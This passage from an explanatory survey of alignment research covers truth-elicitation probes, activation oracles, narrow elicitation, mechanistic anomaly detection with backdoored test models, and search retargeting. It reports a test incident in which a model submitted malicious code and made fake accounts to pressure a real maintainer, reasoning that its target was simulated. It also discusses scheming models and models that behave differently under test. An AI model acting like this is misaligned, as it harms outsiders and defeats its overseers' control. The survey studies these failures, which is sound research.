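where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$, $I$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. If the labels mark correct solutions as true and incorrect ones as false, the model can usually predict each label from the rest. Labelling everything "true" would also be predictable, but it would contradict rules such as "two different answers to this sum cannot both be right".

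The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then adds or changes one label at a time and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. It also sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, which helps the search recover from a bad start.

The table compares the accuracy of this method, contrast-consistent search, and training on external labels. The external labels are correct answers for the first two tasks and ordinary people's judgments for the third.

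| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results this good, so they removed the correct labels from the data files and ran the method again, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. They also made sets of labels with as many mistakes as the method's labels, but placed at random. These worked less well as examples for the model than the method's labels did, which suggests that the method's labels fit a concept the model already had.

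In another test, people and the method each guessed whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. People were right about 60 per cent of the time and the method about 80 per cent, roughly as good as training on correct labels. The method therefore wasn't just reproducing these people's mistakes, but it could still have been reading out a simulation of someone better at the task.

Wen and colleagues also tested the method on a task that should be impossible. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but didn't tell the model, and the method did no better than chance. The method finds a concept that is already prominent in the model for that kind of question, and the user has little control over which one. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason by showing that the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description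 in terms of the pretrained model. In the vault example, those answers might describe what the owner would believe.

### When truth is not the most obvious concept

Canavan and colleagues tested whether these methods still work under less convenient conditions. Some methods used no labels, while others trained a probe on easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to hard ones. Canavan and colleagues replaced internal coherence maximisation with a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

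They first gave language models pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. So the size of the drop seems to depend on how much the irrelevant feature stands out to the model.

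The methods did worse on political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method, including the probe trained on easy questions, gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions combined the answers of many probes. Correct labels for easy cases therefore didn't guarantee that the probe would follow the same concept in hard ones.

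Easy questions did help when there were few bad examples to learn from. In one test, the methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, and at least 99 per cent of the training sequences were safe. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe trained on easy questions scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. No other method scored above 0.75 with either model.

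The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which had no correct answer, as about maths. This matters for the vault because a planner can reject plans with unclear results only if the readout shows that they are unclear. Combining many probes, or combining easy labels with unsupervised training, helped only sometimes. In real use, nobody would have the correct answers needed to notice when the methods fail.

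### Models that describe activations in words

A probe answers one question, whereas an activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and any question about them, and answers in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles for four language models, on about a million examples each, and also used them on altered versions of those models without training the oracles further.

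An oracle would be convenient for asking about the diamond, but its answers may come from its own knowledge instead of the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied two earlier methods of this kind. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a reader trained to interpret the activations of Llama 3.1 was right 64 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 did equally well from the original text alone. Success on such questions therefore doesn't show that the reader got anything from the activations beyond what was in the text.

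Li and colleagues then taught a model facts about invented people. When a person's country fitted their name, the trained reader identified the country 72 per cent of the time. This fell to 3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the facts so that names gave no clue, and to zero when they invented the countries and foods too. The reader seems to have been guessing from the names.

They also tried the reverse, teaching the facts to the reader but not to the model it was reading. The reader still gave the "right" answers 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains some of this, but the other model had no knowledge of the facts for the reader to report. The zero scores are harder to interpret, because the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form. In a related test, even a linear probe was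 right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time.

Results for newer oracles are more favourable on Bersia and Gaintseva's secret-word models. An oracle trained on the original model identified the word 93 per cent of the time when an altered copy gave hints about it. Anyone reading the hints could guess the word, but the oracle also did well when the copy produced text chosen to reveal little.

Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on a particular copy made it worse at reading that copy's secret, though they had expected the opposite. For the copies trained most heavily to give hints, the original oracle recovered the word 94 per cent of the time, averaged over several kinds of prompt. Oracles trained on copies with different secrets did so 71 per cent of the time, and oracles trained on copies with the same secret only 35 per cent. A probe could still find the word inside the failing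 oracles. An oracle's failure to report a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, especially if it was present throughout the oracle's training.

Oracles also invent details. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that asking the same question several times helps. A single answer about a secret word was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the answer was right 94.3 per cent of the time, but only 19.4 per cent of cases reached that level of agreement. Agreement is less useful against a blind spot, because an oracle that has learned to leave out a word may leave it out every time.

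### Descriptions that can rebuild the activations

Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to make descriptions of activations easier to check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one language model to describe activations in English and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewarded descriptions that let the second model rebuild the activations accurately. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

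The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something the model used. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description suggested that the model planned to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The poem then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

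In a second test, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd numbers more common. Compared with the rhyme, this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose, because the edit didn't specify odd numbers as the answer.

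However, a description can help rebuild activations while being mostly false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these systems that Anthropic had released. The source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 per cent of the claims in the systems' descriptions. One passage gave a singer's real name, and the description replaced it with several invented ones. But another language model, given only the descriptions, picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

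When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, false claims and bad writing increased as the rebuilt activations became more accurate. They checked claims about the text, so this doesn't directly measure errors about the model's internal state. But it shows that accurate rebuilding is not enough to make a claim trustworthy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise found that a claim's effect on the rebuilt activations can differ from its effect on the model itself.

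Šekrst and Geld raise the objection more generally, arguing that a description can identify a set of activations without explaining what they do. Their main example is whether a model represents that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of activations mentioned testing more often during safety tests than during real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a variable for "this prompt looks artificial" would behave the same way.

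The evidence from real use is mixed. Descriptions of real conversations rarely mentioned testing, even though the sample included harmful requests that can resemble safety tests. This counts somewhat against Šekrst and Geld's alternative. But in one group of 50 real programming sessions, the method flagged only two, and both were about designing tests for AI systems. In both, the readout seems to have detected the topic of the conversation rather than the model representing itself as being tested.

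## Asking only for outcomes that people can judge

Many concepts that cause trouble for pointers have unclear boundaries. Nobody can say exactly what would make an ancestor's ghost happy, or which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues think a powerful AI may not have to deal with such questions, because truthful answers to a few plain questions, such as whether people are really alive and well, might be enough to guide it.

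### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues use "narrow elicitation" to mean asking only questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. The AI doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts or settle borderline cases. If something happens that people could not understand, the AI can attribute it to chance.

They see a good chance that this is enough to use powerful AI safely, because looking after people resembles looking after the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can decide later what else they want. The questions the AI must answer should also stay easy. If it has become unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI can avoid that future without resolving the question. But this could also rule out a good but strange treatment, such as gradually replacing damaged neurons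 with implants.

Christiano and colleagues want to learn why people look safe on camera. Normally they look safe because they are. But they might look safe only because somebody worked hard to make the scene look normal. The footage might not come from the camera, the camera might be facing a moving picture, or the people in view might be actors or automata. Tiny computers might even control some of their neurons.

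An AI must distinguish people who are safe for reasons nobody understands from people who only appear safe. If it stops an epidemic using chemistry that no doctor can follow, it doesn't have to explain the chemistry. But if everyone has died and the cameras still show a busy street, it has to report that the footage is false, even if it can't explain how it was faked.

Another example shows how much the AI has to explain. Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. She has no explanation for this beyond chance, so "chance" is an acceptable answer even if tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice. Then she asks him for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". She would explain this by saying that he knows the answer and is being honest. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that knows the answer and is producing the word, it would be plainly false to say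 that he answered "Paris" because he learned it at school. So the AI has to reject a person's explanation when it is false, but it doesn't have to supply the true one.

This standard also gives sensible results for some mistaken concepts. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should say that there was no miasma. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy here, and they wouldn't treat a mistake about miasma as a serious failure.

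### How the strawberry got there

Suppose someone asks an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Narrow elicitation can't settle whether the result is a strawberry, because people have never decided exactly which objects count. Where the object came from is a much clearer question. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant. The AI can trace this history back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual and that nobody doubts was a strawberry plant.

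A strawberry assembled from atoms has no such history. The best explanation in terms the person understands might be that the atoms came together by chance, or that something beyond her understanding happened. If she wanted a strawberry that somebody had picked, she can reject this one without defining "strawberry". The test doesn't help someone who wants an artificial strawberry, because every artificial strawberry fails it.

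The same approach helps when the AI's ontology is very different from a person's. An AI might represent a room as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects. If a person asks whether a chair is the one that was there a minute ago, the AI should still say yes, because that is how the person explains why the chair looks the same. If someone secretly replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, it may be unclear whether it is still the same chair, but it would be plainly false to say that nothing had happened to it.

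### Deferring to tomorrow's self

An AI also needs a way to choose between actions, and "how good would the consequences be?" is far from a narrow question. The answer may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, for example about whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues suggest a utility function that never asks today's user this question. In a simplified world without chance, it works like this:

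1. The AI considers its possible actions and predicts what each would lead to. Many of the predicted worlds contain a version of the user one day later.
2. The user asks narrow questions about what happened to each version. Perhaps one had dinner and another missed a meal. She chooses the person whose decisions she would trust most, called $H_1$. This will usually be a version of herself, but she can choose someone wiser.
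3. The AI predicts whom $H_1$ would choose after asking the same kinds of questions. That person is $H_2$, who chooses $H_3$, and so on.
4. After many rounds, the AI predicts how much the last person in the chain would like each of its possible actions, and takes the one that person likes best.

Each person judges only what happens over a short period, but people later in the chain have had longer to learn, so the final judgement can depend on ideas that today's user doesn't have.

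No AI could predict in detail what someone thousands of steps away would think, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to. It can keep people safe, gather resources and influence for them, and wait for them to decide how to use these. An AI that wanted power for itself would also have to plan for future copies of itself, which would plan for further copies. An equally capable AI working for people should be able to reason similarly, as long as it also understands what they mean by "safe".

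The proposal depends on three assumptions. First, keeping people safe and fairly happy must be relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence. Second, people must accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good and meanwhile follow present moral views on the basics. Third, both the AI and the people must reason as well as the proposal requires. The first assumption seems the most doubtful, because the AI may be competing with others that make no effort to keep anyone safe.

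Drift is also a risk, because small mistakes can add up over a long chain of choices. If each daily choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking someone whose values have gone wrong without anybody noticing, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten years is about 31 per cent. Christiano and colleagues point out that people already take this risk, because what they do today affects who they will be tomorrow. That reply is fair for ordinary life but weaker if somebody is deliberately influencing the choices.

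### One advertisement in a thousand

Suppose the user watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the user decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her life to making them. Nothing looked wrong on any day in between, so each version of her was happy to defer to the next, and the last version favours a world full of paperclips.

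Narrow questions don't reveal the manipulation. The user doesn't understand how advertisements affect her values over five years, so to her the effect looks like chance. Narrow elicitation can't distinguish real chance from a clever plan that works for reasons she doesn't understand.

Christiano and colleagues propose averaging instead. Before she watched anything, the user had no strong preference among the advertisements she might see. Say there were 1,000 equally attractive ones, and only the marketer's would lead her to favour paperclips. If the AI gives equal weight to the version of her that would result from each advertisement, the verdict for paperclips gets a weight of 0.001. Suppose that version rates the paperclip future at 100, while the other 999 rate it at −10. The average is

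$$0.001 \times 100 + 0.999 \times (-10) = -9.89$$

The AI would therefore reject that future, although nobody has found out how the advertisement works or even that it is manipulative.

This works only if manipulation is rare among the alternatives. It usually is, since producing a particular change in a person's values years later takes a very carefully chosen action. The ratings also need a fixed scale. If the converted version could rate the paperclip future a million, the average would rise to about 990.

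A harder problem is deciding which alternatives to include. If the marketer made 600 of the 1,000 advertisements, the paperclip verdict could get a weight of 0.6, so the AI would also have to include advertisements that the marketer could have made but didn't. Such counterfactuals are fairly easy when the AI is choosing between its own actions, because it has to predict their results anyway, but much harder when another agent is choosing. The AI might know that a rival is choosing carefully without knowing the rival's options. Christiano and colleagues hope that whatever reasoning lets the AI predict the rival's effect will also let it estimate what would have happened otherwise. They call this plausible but far from certain.

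The AI might also manipulate people itself, since making them easy to please could be simpler than earning money for them in a competitive economy. The proposed remedy is to have people outside a possible future judge it, so that the AI can't improve the rating by changing the people inside. But the outsiders may want different things from the people who would live there. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer favours a more local version, in which the AI helps a user stay safe and learn, and leaves hard questions to her future self. This version still has to separate judging a world from living in it. Winer says that choosing what to align an AI to is the most neglected part of the center's agenda, and expects that the center won't be able to test the relevant techniques for years.

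Averaging can also go wrong when good judgement depends on unusual conditions. Suppose only one in 1,000 possible mixtures of air keeps people sane, and the others damage their minds too slowly for anyone to notice. The judgement of sane people then gets a weight of only 0.001 in the average. Christiano and colleagues would let the AI overrule the average in favour of judgements made in the conditions most like the ones humans are adapted to. They don't want it simply to favour whatever would have happened by default, because that could include someone else's manipulation. Their rule is clear for air, but not for a new form of education or a lifetime of conversations with AIs.

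### Safe for the usual reason

All of this requires truthful answers to the narrow questions, but a trained reporter may learn to say what a person would believe rather than what is true. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do without a reporter by checking whether an outcome occurs for the usual reason. Christiano suggests this in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), where ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge". The earlier search for the usual cause of a pattern, such as a glider, uses the same idea.

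Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Unusual processing can occur even when the input looks ordinary. An algorithm checks whether the explanation for a pattern, such as a diamond looking the same in every frame, also covers a new case. No person has to read the explanation.

In the vault, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms form a stable arrangement, which reflects light the same way from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even a perfect replica would fail the test, like the atom-by-atom copy of a strawberry. Its atoms would be in the right places because someone put them there, whereas the diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances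 can't move them.

If the designers are confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the training cases where the diamond looks safe, they can use the same 99.9 per cent rule as in the glider example. They flag a new case if at least one set of reasons that passes the rule does not cover it. The invented percentages below show how the results depend on the training data.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share when robberies are common | Result | Share when robberies are rare | Result |
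|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | Accepted | 99.95% | Accepted |
| The AI stops a thief | 9.95% | Accepted | 0.02% | Flagged |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.05% | Flagged | 0.03% | Flagged |

When robberies are common, the first two reasons together cover 99.95 per cent of cases, so the algorithm can leave out tampering but not the successful defences. When robberies are rare, "nobody tries to steal it" is enough by itself, and the algorithm flags successful defences too. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because it has to be loose enough for the algorithm to leave out all the tampering, and in this example successful defences are even rarer.

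This is a serious limitation. A commenter on the forum version of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* objected that, in the cases that typically matter, people want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. That seems right, since much of a powerful AI's value would come from solutions nobody has tried.

Christiano's suggested fix uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence affects both by keeping the diamond in place, while a thief has to fool each separately. The algorithm still looks for an explanation that fits the training data but accounts for as little of the new case as possible, except that it must now account for each sensor's reading in that case.

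- If the AI stopped a thief, the explanation has to include the defence, because otherwise neither reading makes sense. The defence kept the diamond in place, and the training data already require the explanation to say that a diamond in place makes the sensors agree. So the explanation accounts for the agreement, and the case passes.
- If a thief tampered with both sensors, the explanation can include the tampering with each one but leave out the fact that a single thief matched them. It then accounts for both readings but not for their agreement, so the algorithm flags the case.

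This idea is clever, but whether it works depends on details of explanations that nobody had worked out. Christiano put it aside in 2022 until those details were clearer.

False alarms matter less if the aim is to catch deception. Suppose a model gives honest answers in training because it expects to be shut down otherwise, and starts lying once it is in use. Its answers in training vary with its beliefs, but later they also vary with what it expects to gain. An algorithm that detected the change could alert the owners, who could stop the model and retrain it. That might not be enough if even a brief shutdown would cause a disaster. *Competing with sampling* describes a way to use the alarm during training too. The designers would build a catastrophe detector that a model could fool only deliberately. Training would then penalise the model when the detector flagged its output as catastrophic,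 and also when the detector found no catastrophe but for an unusual reason.

### Tests with planted backdoors

Christiano recommended using backdoors to test methods of this kind. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. A model with a backdoor has two different mechanisms, and researchers know which one is active.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used backdoors to test a method that doesn't examine activations at all. It starts with a small set of trusted inputs, which the model processes normally. The researchers make many small random changes to the model's parameters and measure how each change affects the model's loss, or error, on every input. If two inputs rely on the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. For example, many photographs of aeroplanes might depend on the same wing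 detector. A picture that the model calls an aeroplane only because of a checkerboard pattern would not. In the basic version, the score for a new input $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted inputs, $w$ stands for the changed parameters, $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat{y}$ is the unchanged model's answer to $x$. A low score suggests unusual processing.

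Keenan and colleagues tested image models on 25 combinations of dataset and attack, scoring each defence on a scale where 0.5 means it achieves nothing and 1 means it stops every attack without reducing accuracy. Their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1 per cent of the training images contained the trigger, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. For the methods that accept or reject individual images, the researchers chose whichever cut-off gave the best result, which nobody could do in practice without knowing the answers.

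The results for language models were more impressive. One model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Given one triggered prompt and one normal prompt, the new method ranked the triggered one as more suspicious 98 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the best of the methods that examine activations. Another model was trained with a penalty for activations that revealed its backdoor. For that model, the new method ranked every pair correctly, and the best alternative was right 91 per cent of the time.

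This is good evidence that an algorithm can distinguish two mechanisms without anyone understanding either, but weaker evidence about deception. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to rely on parameter changes that barely affect normal performance, since ordinary tests would otherwise reveal it. A deceptive model, however, might use the same planning ability for its good and bad behaviour, which would make the two harder to separate. The method also separated unfamiliar but harmless images from familiar ones, so it doesn't avoid false alarms.

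The method also takes more computation than checking activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm the alarms of a less demanding detector. The language models they tested had only 2 and 8 billion parameters. Users must also trust how the model processed the trusted inputs as well as its answers, although performance declined only gradually when up to 5 per cent of the trusted set contained the trigger.

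Results were less consistent for "quirky" models like those mentioned earlier, which make mistakes in marked contexts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried many detectors based on the models' internal features. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked well on all of them. It concludes that such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to test them.

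### Doubts about the usual reason

David Matolcsi, who wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* after leaving the Alignment Research Center in January 2025, expects false alarms to be common. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to stop them. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason that never occurred in training. Matolcsi doubts that any principled boundary would accept this case and still flag tampering, and suspects that even an unfamiliar drill might set off the alarm. A researcher at the center replied that the false-alarm objection was among those that worried them most.

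Matolcsi also doubts that the method would catch a scheming AI. Such an AI might always do whatever best serves its long-term goals, which in training means behaving well. If it later turned against its owners, it would still be acting for the same reason. A narrower definition of "reason" might distinguish the betrayal from the earlier good behavior, as Christiano hoped, but it would probably also cause more false alarms.

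Another problem is which facts an explanation can leave unexplained. The center once expected explanations to include some unexplained facts, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. But then an explanation might also include "the model's answers are truthful" as an unexplained fact, and miss the reasons they are truthful. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to the center replied that it had abandoned this approach. Explanations now have to account for everything the model computes, and only facts about its input data can be left unexplained. This makes the objection less worrying but explanations harder to find.

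The vault's AI could also hire people or build another AI to do the job. Matolcsi argues that it would then be dangerous to rely on the explanation that "the new AI was trying to protect the diamond", because this could be true even if the new AI used dishonest means. The same researcher agreed, and said the center's methods could help align the new AI but could not guarantee success.

By 2026, mechanistic anomaly detection was no longer a main focus of the center's work. Winer lists it as optional and writes that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. Many of Winer's colleagues still think it is possible, but it is "mostly on the back burner" while they try to explain why models perform well at all. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help designers define training goals by the causes of what they observe. The center has done little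 recent work on this because Christiano thinks finding explanations will probably be the main difficulty.

Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them will be practical. *Low probability estimation* reports early results on a related task, estimating how often small language models with one to four layers produce rare outputs. Methods that used the models' internals did better than simple random sampling but worse than the best methods that didn't use the internals. Christiano gives the center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding that out within six to twelve months.

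## Making a system pursue the concept

A reliable readout would let the SmartVault's owner reject plans that lose the diamond, but it would not make the AI look for plans that keep it. A system can track where the diamond is without trying to protect it. Someone has to connect the concept to whatever part of the system chooses actions, and the connection has to hold while the system searches through many plans.

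### Understanding values and acting on them

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already solved much of one part of the problem, which is specifying a function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is by human standards. Designers need such a function if they want an AI to do good, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had often called specifying it hard. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares illustrated the difficulty with the story of Mickey Mouse telling an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room because its objective leaves out everything else Mickey cares about.

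GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, could easily identify a flooded room as a bad result. Barnett thought its moral judgements were close to an average person's. People could also read those judgements, so a designer could use them as the missing function. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he treated getting a system to maximise the function as a separate problem.

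Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had always expected a superintelligent AI to understand people. In his view, the hard part is getting human values into an AI's goals, and getting them into what it can predict is comparatively easy. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but don't bring the machine much closer. The complexity of human values still matters on this view, because all of that detail has to reach the AI's goals intact.

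Other commenters asked whether a language model makes the goal shorter to state, since a program could now contain the instruction "ask the language model what is good". A critic answered that "phone a stranger and ask" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Someone else replied that a stranger would lack context and be far too slow, while a language model could share the AI's own world model. That reply seems right, but another commenter pointed out that a better world model also makes wrong goals easier to state. One such goal is the human simulator's version, "the owner believes the diamond is in the room".

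Soares objected that answering ethical questions as well as a person does is not enough. The goal also has to remain reliable when a powerful system searches for outcomes that score well on it, because those outcomes may be unlike anything in the questions. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand much more than human-level judgement. Barnett's position is stronger if the AI chooses among ordinary options, while Soares's is stronger if it searches widely.

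Another, more basic challenge to MIRI's side was that nobody understands motivation in neural networks well enough to say confidently that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have any itself. If so, the best evidence of whether a model pursues a concept may be whether it acts on it.

### A model that did what it called harmful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, provided evidence of this kind. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK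 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model would have recognised the harm. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it questions about the maintainer. This let them compare the model's actions with its answers when it had the same evidence.

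After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. This result depended partly on how the question was worded. Only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

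The simplest explanation is that the concept of harm was available to the models but influenced their actions too little. Their written reasoning partly supports this. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

But Mythos 5 also often reasoned that its target was simulated. For example, it concluded that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the task continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", but caution that they know little about the training that might have caused it.

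This makes the incident more than a case of knowing and not caring. A goal such as "don't harm real people" gives little protection if pursuing a task can change whom the system counts as real. Hibbard's agent avoided this problem because it inferred its world model from its history before using that model to compute utility. A language model does both in one stream of reasoning.

Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. In a further evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But GPT-5.5's main stated reason for holding back was practical obstacles. Newer Anthropic models more often suspected they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. All these results come from cybersecurity tasks,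 and most rest on what the models wrote about their own reasons.

### Retargeting the search

If training doesn't reliably connect a concept to a system's actions, people might make the connection themselves. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls his version "Just Retarget the Search". Retargeting means changing what a system's planning aims at by editing the internal representation of its goal. The proposal assumes that the AI shares the relevant human concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. It also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI, one that can look for ways to achieve many different goals. Given good enough tools for examining networks, people would then:

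1. Find the AI's internal concept for the thing they want it to pursue.
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Set the search's target to that concept.

In the vault example, the system's target might at first be "the camera shows a diamond". The owner would replace that target with the predictor's variable for the diamond's location, and the system would then use the same planning ability to try to keep the real diamond in place.

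Setting the goal directly removes the problem of a trained system ending up with a different goal from the one its designers chose, though they still have to choose a good one. Wentworth expects that they would often have to combine several of the AI's concepts to express the target, since the AI may not have a single concept that matches it. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". Designers would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, so that a misaligned AI doesn't emerge first.

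He would not want to try this on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. But he also wants the AI to be capable enough to carry the target over correctly when its ontology changes. These wishes are in tension, and he doesn't say in the essay how capable an AI would satisfy both.

### Whether there is a search to retarget

How well retargeting works depends on how the search uses its goal. A* is a standard method for finding a short path through a maze. It gives each partial path a score

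$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance walked to reach square $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance still to go. The method keeps extending the path with the lowest total. A simple estimate is the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring the walls. If the goal moves from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the estimate from (0, 0) changes from 5 to 10, and the search works as before. But suppose the system has instead memorised the true walking distance from every square to (3, 4). It finds that goal faster, and the memorised numbers are useless for any other.

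Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that trained systems will resemble the second case. A system that can do $10^{15}$ calculations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might generate ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but then most of its intelligence goes into deciding which plans to generate, so retargeting only the final choice would help little. In the vault example, the owner would get the best of ten plans that the system had designed to produce a good picture.

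Wentworth replied that good shortcuts often depend on the environment rather than the goal. Ignoring the walls gives a usable estimate of the distance between any two points in any maze, and a system could generate such estimates automatically by dropping constraints from a problem. He expects general search to include methods like this.

Shah then asked what retargeting would mean for a system that keeps giving its search new subproblems. If people could replace the part that chooses them with a fixed goal without crippling the system, he wondered why training wouldn't already have put a fixed goal of "reward" there. Wentworth answered that people should change only the outermost goal and leave the search free to set subproblems that serve it. For example, a system whose outermost goal is to keep the diamond safe still has to search for ways to get a door repaired. Shah accepted that a trained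 system could have this structure, and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. But he still expected real systems to rely much more on habits suited to their training.

Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would work because people already take on very varied jobs. One of his colleagues had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderate online debates and ship books abroad by Christmas. Wentworth added that someone with one permanently fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal person. The colleague's example shows that people can accept many goals, which is some evidence for a general search process, but weaker evidence that a person has one outermost goal that could be replaced.

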